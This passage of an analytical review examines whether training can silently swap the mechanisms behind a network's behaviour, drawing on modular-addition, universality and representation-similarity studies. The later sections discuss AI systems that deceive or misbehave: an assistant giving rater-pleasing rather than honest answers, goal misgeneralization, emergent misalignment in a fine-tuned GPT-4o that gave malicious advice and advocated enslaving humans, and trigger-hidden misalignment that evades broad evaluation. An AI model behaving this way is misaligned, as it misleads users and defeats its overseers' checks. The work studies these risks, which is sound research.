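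In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in a smaller model. After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. This looks like gradual harm from long pretraining, whereas mode-hopping goes in both directions.

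#### Measures of complexity as predictors

Wen and colleagues tested whether the simplicity of a model's internal activity predicts which checkpoints generalise well. Their measures were based on how many directions the activity or the gradients occupy, how large the gradients are, and how similar the gradients are between examples. They calculated each measure's correlation with generalisation at every layer, then reported the layer with the strongest result for that measure.

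The average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but choosing the best of many layers inflates them, and a random measure reached 0.4 by the same procedure. Some measures had a strong positive correlation at one layer and a strong negative one at another. Checkpoints that generalised well could have either simple or complex activity.

This result shows that these particular measures fail as general predictors of generalisation. The blog post went further and presented it as a refutation of the belief that simpler solutions generalise better. But the study did not estimate the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ from singular learning theory, and a negative result for one notion of simplicity need not hold for the others.

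### Expansion and compression of internal activity

One of those measures, called RankMe, is central to Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. It summarises how widely a model's internal activity is spread. The researchers ran 15,000 pieces of text through each checkpoint and recorded the activity at the last token. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation that lies along the $i$-th main direction, then

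$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If four directions each carry 25% of the variation, RankMe is 4. If one direction carries 97% and the other three carry 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2.

In the OLMo and Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, pretraining loss fell almost steadily, while RankMe dropped at the very start, rose two- to threefold, and then fell again. During the rise, the Pythia models' output came to resemble the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. During the later fall, that resemblance levelled off and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose abruptly. OLMo-2 7B seemed to go through a further expansion and compression late in pretraining.

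These phases show that a model can change greatly internally while its loss curve stays steady, but they do not show two mechanisms that fit the same data. The model also gets better at ordinary tasks during them. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

They then followed an 8-billion-parameter model through three kinds of further training. RankMe rose during *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example answers, and during *preference optimisation*, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a mathematical result is correct.

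Li and colleagues conclude that the first two methods improve in-distribution performance but reduce off-distribution robustness. Their main experiment supports the narrower claim that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to its fine-tuning data, as Springer and colleagues' result also shows. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B from successive pretraining checkpoints on one dataset of conversations. With longer pretraining, the loss after fine-tuning fell on that dataset and rose on a different one. Because the fine-tuning was the same throughout, the experiment does not isolate its effect, and the off-distribution test did not cover preference optimisation.

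Reinforcement learning had a different drawback. On a set of competition problems, the trained model solved more than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256, so a test with few attempts would show only the improvement. Training had apparently made good answers more frequent in general, but made those that were already rare even rarer.

### Swaps that broaden generalisation and swaps that narrow it

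The later mechanism worked on more inputs than the earlier one in modular addition and question formation, but on fewer in the character-labelling task, because the network lost its ability to use new labels. OLMo3-32B made both kinds of change within 40 billion tokens.

Some of the difference comes from what training penalises. In both modular addition and the character-labelling task, weight decay favoured the more general mechanism because it needed smaller weights. Without weight decay, the method that relied on stored labels had a slight advantage in loss. When the prompt contained an exact match, that advantage apparently disappeared and copying survived. Which mechanism replaces the other therefore depends on details of the data and training settings that have little to do with which one the developer would prefer.

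What counts as "broader" also depends on the test. When the labels on the prompt's examples are flipped, Wen and colleagues count it as better for a model to follow them and call a positive review negative. A developer who wants a model to keep to what it has learned when a prompt is misleading would count that answer as worse.

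## Evidence that independently trained networks converge

A network can swap mechanisms only if another mechanism is available. In many experiments, researchers chose tasks because two mechanisms fit the data, so the results can't show how often ordinary training allows more than one. If the data and architecture lead nearly every network to the same solution, there are few alternatives, and a network that has found the usual solution will probably keep it. This is the best reason to doubt that arbitrary swaps are common.

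*Universality* is the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong universality, in which the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, from weak universality, in which models share underlying principles but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary circuits. If strong universality holds, a network has no other mechanism to change to. Weak universality allows alternatives, and a change from one to another matters if they ever give different answers.

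### One algorithm in many versions

Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine elements of a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Given two elements, $a$ and $b$, the network has to output their combination, $ab$. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form the group $S_5$, and doing one rearrangement after another gives a rearrangement that is also in the group. Addition modulo 113 is the same kind of task, in which the operations are turns of a clock with 113 positions.

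The researchers proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It uses a *matrix representation* $\rho$, which assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, multiply the result by $\rho(c^{-1})$, the matrix that undoes $c$, and add up the diagonal entries. This sum is the logit of $c$. It is largest when $c = ab$, because the two matrices then cancel to the identity matrix.

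For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum in the third step is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in two architectures trained on seven groups, with four seeds each. In their main $S_5$ network, removing the most important product $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden activity raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, higher than the loss of about 4.8 from guessing uniformly among the 120 answers.

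The choice of matrices varied, however. $S_5$ has several basic representations, and a network can use any combination that identifies the answer. Across 50 seeds, most networks learned two of them, but some learned others or more than two, and the order of learning varied. Networks also learned one four-dimensional representation more often than another that would have performed better for the same weight norm, so efficiency alone doesn't predict which representations a network learns. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results support weak universality and count against the strong form.

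Researchers disagree even about what the shared algorithm is. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explains networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects (the groups $S_5$ and $S_6$) using *cosets*, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. On a clock with six positions, for instance, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a more complete account as a step towards unifying the two explanations. They tested it by turning it into a proof about each network's accuracy. For 45% of their $S_5$ networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The weaker guarantees for the rest do not show that those networks use a different algorithm, because the explanation could be missing something or the proof could be too loose.

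These differences need not affect any answer. The $S_5$ task has 14,400 possible inputs, and two networks that get all of them right compute the same function even if they use different matrices.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. Both algorithms represent each number as a point on a circle. The "clock" is the trigonometric algorithm, which adds the angles of the two points. The "pizza" takes their midpoint. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

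For a single frequency $k$, the two algorithms give answer $c$ these logits:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $w_k = 2\pi k/59$. The pizza's extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The table gives the logit of the correct answer for three pairs that add up to 29, with $k = 1$.

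| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 14 + 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 + 22 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0 + 29 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 3 + 9 and 4 + 10 both have their midpoint at the centre, although the answers are 0 and 2. With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the extra factor can be small but never zero. It multiplies all 59 logits for a pair by the same positive number, so the highest logit stays the highest. Adding several frequencies doesn't change this, because every term is largest at the right answer. In exact arithmetic, the clock and the pizza are therefore different mechanisms that give the same answer for all 3,481 pairs.

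Pizza and clock networks do differ in confidence and in how they respond to damage. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network's input representation, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles scored 100%. The pizza network normally avoids errors by combining circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

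The trained networks agree partly because of how they were selected. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs, tested on the other 20%, and discarded the minority of runs that scored below 100% on the test. More fundamentally, the two sets together contain every valid input, so there are no other inputs on which the networks could diverge. Experiments on modular addition can show that networks differ internally, but they provide little evidence about tasks in which the training distribution covers only some of the possible inputs.

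The same experiments also show that the architecture strongly affects which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues varied the *attention rate*, which runs from 0, where the network attends to both numbers equally, to 1, which is ordinary attention. Networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm at low rates and the clock at high rates. The changeover came at a higher rate in wider networks. In one run with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually faded. This may be a harmless mechanism swap, although the evidence is a pattern in one network's logits.

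*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers as a "robust empirical regularity" and cites Zhong and colleagues among its sources. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, however, only 34.31% of successful one-layer Transformers met the criterion for circular representations, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The criterion was strict, so some of the others may have been nearly circular, but the researchers also found lines and three-dimensional curves, and they left those networks for later study.

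### Variants of one scheme

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the clock and the pizza are less different than they appear. It compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10.

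A prime such as 59 can't be split in this way, so the networks use an approximate version. Each hidden unit responds when the answer is in a particular group of neighbouring numbers on the circle for one frequency. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so a few frequencies are enough to single out the answer.

McCracken and colleagues calculated how many frequencies that takes. Suppose a network picks $m$ frequencies at random for addition modulo $n$. With probability at least $\rho$ (here just a number), the right answer's logit beats every other by more than $\delta m$ if

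$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.1$, six frequencies are enough for $n = 59$ and nine for $n = 5{,}900$. In trained networks of several designs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of $n$.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock algorithm does not occur in practice. They took one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the input to the hidden units for a single frequency. In both networks this input formed a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. Networks that received the two numbers' representations side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus, or ring shape, in four dimensions, so there is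 still more than one arrangement. The shared shape at one layer also doesn't explain why the clock and pizza networks reacted differently when Zhong and colleagues removed circles.

How far these networks converge depends partly on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare their scheme to a search procedure that one programmer implements with a queue and another with a linked list. That is a reasonable way to define an algorithm, but almost any two correct programs look alike if the description is loose enough. For example, the two parenthesis rules discussed earlier both "check whether the brackets balance", yet they disagree about ")(". To rule out a hidden change of mechanism, researchers would need a description detailed enough to predict answers on inputs that distinguish the mechanisms. Modular addition can't show how much detail that takes because the correct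 networks agree on every input.

### Similar representations in larger models

In large models, researchers usually compare *representations*, the patterns of activity that inputs produce, because they can't yet recover whole algorithms. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of convergence. It proposes that networks trained on diverse data develop increasingly similar representations, even if they have different architectures or process different kinds of data, because the data all reflect the same world. One mechanism it suggests is that each added task rules out some of the representations that could support the earlier ones.

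A common measure of similarity is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Researchers run the same $n$ inputs through two networks and store the activity in tables $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and each column shifted to have an average of zero. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of activity are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Other measures count how often two networks agree about which inputs are most similar to one another.

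All these measures depend on the choice of inputs, so a perfect score on the training data doesn't guarantee any similarity on a different set of inputs. Suppose one network represents only $x_1$ and another only $x_2$, as in the two-input example. On the training data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, so CKA is 1. On the inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) together, CKA is 0.

Even when measured on unfamiliar inputs, CKA can miss differences in how networks behave. In the waterbird example, two networks can compute identical core and shortcut features and differ only in their final weights, (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their features have a CKA of 1 on every set of images, including images where the core and shortcut features conflict and the networks give opposite answers.

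#### A controlled test with cities

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) tested whether adding tasks makes representations converge. The seven tasks were geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two line segments cross. He trained small Transformers on these tasks, giving them only the cities' identification numbers and the answers, not the coordinates.

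Networks trained on a single task each represented the cities in very different ways, even though nearly all answered accurately. The distance task produced thread-like shapes and the angle task a curved sheet, and CKA varied considerably between seeds. When each network was trained on two or three tasks, average CKA between networks rose to about 0.85 in the later layers, even when the networks had no task in common. CKA also varied less between seeds. In the training runs that Park examined, the representation settled within about the first 15% of training, while accuracy kept improving.

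This supports the convergence argument, at least for one architecture and one artificial world. It also shows that networks can perform well on a single task without learning the same representation. But adding tasks eliminates only representations that do badly on those tasks, so it doesn't directly affect alternatives that differ only on inputs none of the tasks cover.

Park then took a network trained on all seven tasks and introduced Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. He fine-tuned the network on questions about Atlantis from one task, together with some of the original data and a small set of examples from all tasks, and tested whether it could use the new cities in the other tasks. Fine-tuning on angles helped with every task, but fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances.

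Park also fine-tuned on every pair of tasks and expected each pair to do at least as well as the better of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included the distance task often did worse. Park then trained a simple probe on the original cities and used it to locate Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times larger after fine-tuning that included distance. A network pretrained with Atlantis from the start located it as accurately as any other city, so Atlantis's position in the ocean did not cause the larger errors.

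All the fine-tuning runs used the same kind of well-organised pretrained network, so its organisation did not determine what it would learn next. Park describes the results as correlational, and only one of his seven tasks had this effect. Yang and Park's experiment with 278 networks, described earlier, used nearly the same cities and also found that similar pretraining scores did not lead to similar results after fine-tuning.

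#### Fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues raise a different objection in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared networks that produce the same image, some trained by gradient descent and others evolved through an open-ended search, and found very different internal representations. The evolved networks tended to represent each part of the image in an organised way. The trained networks split single concepts into pieces and mixed unrelated ones together, which the researchers call a *fractured entangled representation*.

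As with the clock and the pizza, the networks give the same outputs, here over the whole image, but differ internally. Kumar and colleagues suspect that such fracturing harms generalisation and further learning in large models, but a network that draws one image is weak evidence for that. Their result shows that matching outputs, even on every input, are not evidence of matching internals. It doesn't show that separate gradient-descent runs fail to converge, because they compared gradient descent with a different search method.

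### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Networks with different internals could still behave alike, so their scores are more direct evidence. Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models' accuracy on familiar data and on shifted versions of the same task in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). The two accuracies were strongly correlated for a wide range of models and shifts. If this held everywhere, a developer could predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data.

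The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for Camelyon17, a dataset in which models detect tumours in tissue from an unfamiliar hospital. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which models with better ordinary scores do worse off-distribution. They argue that earlier studies could miss such cases because of those studies' choice of models.

Even a strong correlation between in-distribution and off-distribution scores mostly reflects differences between good and bad models. In a hidden mechanism swap, the two checkpoints have the same in-distribution score, so the fitted line predicts the same off-distribution score for both. How far such models scatter around the line is therefore the relevant evidence. In the study of 100 BERTs, models with nearly equal in-distribution scores varied very widely in their scores on one set of disambiguating inputs.

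*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) provides the best counterexample to that result. It collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, wildlife cameras or programmers' code. The researchers trained standard models at least three times on each dataset. Performance was much lower off-distribution than in-distribution, but not much more variable between runs, with an average standard deviation of 2.6% off-distribution and 2.0% in-distribution, excluding two datasets.

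Scores varied much more off-distribution only on the two excluded datasets, CivilComments and Amazon. For CivilComments, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on average accuracy and 3.6 points on the worst-performing group. Koh and colleagues left both datasets out because scores on smaller groups vary more. That is a fair statistical reason, but underspecified models are also most likely to vary on rare groups. Recalculating from their published results for the other eight datasets gives about 2.1 and 2.2, so the true gap may be even smaller than the one they report.

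There are some further reasons for caution. In five of the eight datasets, the in-distribution figure comes from models trained on a different mixture of data, so it isn't the same models' score on familiar inputs. The other three do allow that comparison:

| Dataset | Standard deviation, in-distribution | Standard deviation, off-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animals in camera photographs) | 1.4 | 1.3 |
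| Camelyon17 (tumours) | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Py150 (code completion) | 0.4 | 0.1 |

These spreads are similar too, but the tumour models varied so much on familiar hospitals that they hardly count as equivalent. With only about three runs per dataset, a rare bad seed could also go unnoticed.

Koh and colleagues suggest that their choice of data may explain the low variation. WILDS provides training examples from many sources, which gives a model less opportunity to rely on the peculiarities of any one source. They also used a separate off-distribution validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so they had already selected for off-distribution performance. Their result is good evidence that underspecification isn't equally severe everywhere, but it doesn't show what happens if a developer selects models using only familiar data.

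### When convergence is a reason to expect stability

Convergence is most reassuring for behaviour that the training data cover thoroughly. In modular addition, a network can replace one correct algorithm with another without changing its answers. If a new mechanism gave wrong answers on common inputs, the loss would rise and training would tend to correct it. This stability doesn't require networks to share circuits, so the failure of strong universality does little to weaken it.

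There is reasonable evidence that a model trained on data from many sources will have a similar average score from one training run to the next under ordinary changes in conditions, such as a new hospital or camera. Individual answers are less predictable, since even the ResNet-50 copies with nearly equal accuracy disagreed about many ordinary images.

The argument is much weaker for inputs that almost never appear in the training data and on which two otherwise successful rules give different outputs. No training task directly penalises either rule on those inputs, and networks trained from different seeds behaved very differently in the grammar and BERT experiments. The argument is also weak for predicting how a network will respond to further training, as the Atlantis experiment shows.

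Networks that end up similar may still have swapped mechanisms during training. All five of Nanda and colleagues' main modular-addition runs ended with the same general algorithm, but it replaced memorisation. If every run makes the same swap, the swap is predictable, and a developer could look for it by repeating a small version of the training. Runs may also converge on a mechanism the developer doesn't want. All 100 BERTs failed on passive sentences, and in the simplicity-bias experiments, whole ensembles of networks relied on the same easy feature.

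## The argument applied to an AI system's dispositions

A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as honesty or deference to instructions. In an AI system built on a neural network, some mechanism has to produce that tendency, so a mechanism swap could change it. The argument that this could happen without anyone noticing has four premises:

1. The training and test data leave some behaviour that matters for safety undetermined.
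2. Continued training can replace the mechanism behind a disposition.
3. Nothing requires the replacement to act as the old mechanism did on unfamiliar inputs.
4. Developers check the disposition on familiar inputs.

Suppose that training rewards an assistant for answers that human raters mark as correct, and that the raters can reliably check the answer to every question used in training and testing. The assistant could have a mechanism that gives the answer its knowledge supports, or one that gives the answer a rater would accept. The two mechanisms agree on all of these questions but may differ on a question that no rater can check. If the second replaced the first, the assistant would look as honest in testing as it did before.

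### Where the argument comes from

One source is the "sharp left turn", a scenario that Nate Soares described in 2022. In his account, an AI system's capabilities begin to generalise far beyond its training, to many new domains, but its good behaviour turns out to be too shallow to extend with them. Alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition, and people don't manage to intervene. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) reviews the debate about this scenario.

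The second claim is that a technique may work because of how the current version of a system operates, while a later version gets its abilities in some other way. This could happen through a mechanism swap, in which training replaces a collection of narrow heuristics with a general way of learning. The technique that kept the heuristics well behaved might have no effect on their replacement.

The sharp left turn doesn't require a swap, however. Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it gave them drives such as hunger and sexual desire. People still have those drives, but with contraception, acting on them leads to fewer children. The mechanism stayed the same while the situation changed. In a hidden swap, the mechanism itself changes, so the same unfamiliar input would get a different response before and after further training.

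The other source is the position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who point out that most alignment methods work by shaping the data a model learns from, whether example answers or human preferences between answers. Developers therefore influence the mechanism only indirectly.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that training data could fail to produce the intended behaviour even if that behaviour were the single best solution. Human values involve many exceptions and edge cases, so a simpler heuristic might satisfy most of the training examples. According to their free-energy calculation, a learner can prefer the simpler solution until it has seen enough data. Further training moves the learner towards the intended behaviour in that calculation, so the danger is that training stops before the learner switches. Compression, in which developers remove weights or store them less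 precisely so that a model can run on a phone or a robot, could work in the other direction. They expect it to trade performance for lower complexity, though they report no experiment in which it changed a disposition.

### Goals that training leaves ambiguous

The clearest evidence for the first premise comes from *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for an agent that keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else scored. During training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored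 it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

To separate this from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, or it is an unoptimised program $d$, which they call a device:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

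Each $\eta$ gives the prior probability of a reward function or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is still larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its paths. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a calculated probability above 0.99 of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is impractical for large environments.

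Even the parts of a single agent can generalize differently from the same training. The CoinRun agent had a policy, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions at the end wall, with or without a coin. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy moved the agent through it all 114 times the agent got there.

In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it preferred colour to shape, as Hermann and Lampinen's image networks did.

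These experiments show that training can leave a goal ambiguous. They don't show a swap, because Langosco and colleagues did not find an agent that sought the coin and later switched to going right. The failures appeared consistently across seeds, which suggests a shared bias towards the easier goal.

An optimist can reply that a small change to the training data can remove the ambiguity. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, agents learned to go for the coin far more reliably, even though ignoring it in those levels would have lost them at most 2% of their reward. Language models' training data are also much more varied than a video game's levels. A commenter on Byrnes's review points out that these models learn from court judgments, philosophy books and long debates about how AI systems ought to behave.

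But somebody had to know that the coin's position was the problem, and a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game, the reward was a piece of cheese that always lay somewhere in the upper right. Agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why rare examples can fail to correct a wrong goal. Standard training maximises average reward. If one CoinRun level in 1,000 separated the two goals, an agent that always went right would lose at most 0.01 points per level on average, and an imperfect optimiser might never correct that. The alternative is to minimise the maximum *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the agent's own. In a level where the agent misses the coin, regret is 10 points however rare such levels are.

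The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy the theory describes. These methods can help only if the training environment can produce levels that separate the goals.

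One could also accept the ambiguity but deny that it matters. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) discuss an old puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Where most small black dots are flies, either aim feeds the frog. They argue that training likewise only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is persuasive for a frog in its usual habitat, but less so for a widely used AI system, because users can give it inputs that its developers never considered and a rare failure could be serious.

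### Further training and broad changes of conduct

The most relevant evidence for the second premise is emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans on tasks unrelated to coding.

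The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), later appeared in *Nature*. According to a Japanese-language press summary (Nature Asia, 2026), the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. The summary also reports that on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original.

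The researchers changed the training data, and the model's behaviour changed on the fine-tuning task as well as elsewhere, so this is not a pure mechanism swap. Anyone who checked the model's code for security flaws would have noticed the change. The result shows that training can alter broad dispositions that the new examples never mention, but it doesn't show that a disposition will change while the data and the familiar behaviour stay the same.

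The broad misalignment did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A plausible explanation is that the original examples fit both "write unsafe code" and "act against the user", and that an innocent reason for the request makes the second fit less well. *Emergent Misalignment* leaves a comprehensive explanation to future work.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a case closer to routine training. The researchers fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Broad misalignment may therefore not require deliberately harmful examples, but the fine-tuning still used new data.

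The same study also offers a rough comparison of models with similar training loss. In most cases, models became less harmless as their loss on the narrow task fell. The slides for *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* add that the harmlessness scores fluctuated more noticeably at low loss, but those scores came from only 24 questions. In the search across learning schedules mentioned earlier, some runs were better aligned than runs with higher loss, but the largest such gap shrank as the researchers added evaluation questions. At least some of the apparent variation was probably sampling noise.

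#### Representations that survive

The best objection to the second premise is that a disposition may depend on representations that later training leaves intact. A model that refuses to help with a crime needs some representation of harm. That representation also helps it understand stories, news and law, so further training on general text is likely to preserve it.

Some evidence suggests that earlier representations continue to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the researchers recorded models' internal activity on the evaluation questions before the narrow fine-tuning. This activity alone predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how well aligned the answers were afterwards. The models still became misaligned, so their earlier learning helped determine which questions they answered badly but did not preserve their old behavior.

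A late checkpoint of Izmailov and colleagues' image network likewise still represented the core feature but classified the hardest images much worse. A disposition should be easier to restore if its representation survives, but the output also has to depend on that representation.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suspect that the structures behind alignment are more fragile than those behind core capabilities. They cite research in which further fine-tuning easily undid a model's safety training. They acknowledge that researchers know little about how robust different kinds of structure are to different changes in the data.

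### How a replacement might extrapolate

The third premise is nearly true by definition, as the two-input example showed. Whether training tends to produce replacements that generalize well is a more interesting question. In modular addition, the replacement needed smaller weights and also gave the right answers on new pairs. If dispositions follow the same pattern, a swap might turn separate honest habits into more consistent honesty.

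A simple mechanism can also extend the wrong behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code could in principle change a model's behaviour only on code or more generally. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which general misalignment was much easier to reach than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability. In this case, the bias toward easy solutions spread bad behaviour to more situations.

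*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses agents that plan, which may use one model to predict the results of their actions and another to judge how good those results are. Improving poor predictions makes such an agent act better in new situations, but if its judgement of the results is biased, better predictions make it more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. Methods that usually improve generalisation may therefore be useless or harmful.

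#### Whether alignment or capability extends further

Byrnes sets out two opposing views on whether an AI system's good behaviour will extend as far as its abilities. The pessimistic view, which he takes from Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is based on a difference in feedback. When a system has false beliefs, its predictions turn out wrong, which reveals the error. If its goals match the intended ones only on the cases that developers test, no similar feedback reveals the mismatch.

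This asymmetry applies mainly to a system that keeps learning from new experience. A network with fixed weights gets no correction for either kind of failure. Some of the addition networks failed on 100-digit sums, even though addition has right answers. The loss would penalise a change of mechanism that damaged either an ability or a disposition, as long as the training data exercised it.

The optimistic view, which Byrnes attributes to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, is that alignment extends further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still object to making one. If an AI system learns such preferences, they can guide it beyond its present abilities, and it can ask a person when it is unsure.

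Byrnes thinks the disagreement depends partly on how much the system does without supervision. He is most concerned about AI that can generate ideas, judge which ones make sense and keep building on the results by itself. Such a system would keep changing its own concepts and options, so a motivation that had worked earlier might lead it to do something quite different. He thinks the models available when he wrote did not do this to any significant degree, but he leans towards pessimism about future models that do.

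The commenter who stressed the variety of training data also argued that progress is fairly gradual, which lets developers correct each generation of models before the next. Byrnes replied that experience with models from before the transition can't settle what will happen after it. His reply is logically right, but it also means little direct evidence supports his pessimism.

The optimistic view doesn't establish that a model will still act on its understanding of human preferences after a mechanism swap. The model may understand those preferences well enough to apply them in unfamiliar situations, and further training may even improve that understanding, but the mechanism that controls its actions may stop using it. The pessimistic view is also incomplete, because arguing that a model's goals extend poorly to new situations gives no reason to think that training will replace them with worse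 ones.

### Checks that go beyond familiar inputs

Taken literally, the fourth premise is false of much current research. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by testing a model on questions unrelated to its fine-tuning task, and they built automated evaluations to do this systematically. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* used 320 questions about harmfulness and 1,414 general questions like those users ask. Many of these questions probably resemble something in the models' earlier training, but they are far from the narrow data used for fine-tuning.

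The argument therefore needs a weaker premise, that the checks leave out the particular inputs on which the old and new mechanisms differ. A broad evaluation makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because small features of a question can matter. In the same study, models usually gave less aligned answers to plainly worded questions than to questions the researchers had put into a template or JSON, a data format. An evaluation that used only formatted questions would have underestimated the problem.

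*Emergent Misalignment* also reports a more extreme case. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the models became misaligned only when it was present. Someone who didn't know the trigger could have asked about many subjects without finding anything wrong, so even a wide evaluation can miss a disposition. But the researchers put the trigger into the training data themselves, so the experiment is little evidence of how often ordinary training creates a disposition that is so well hidden.

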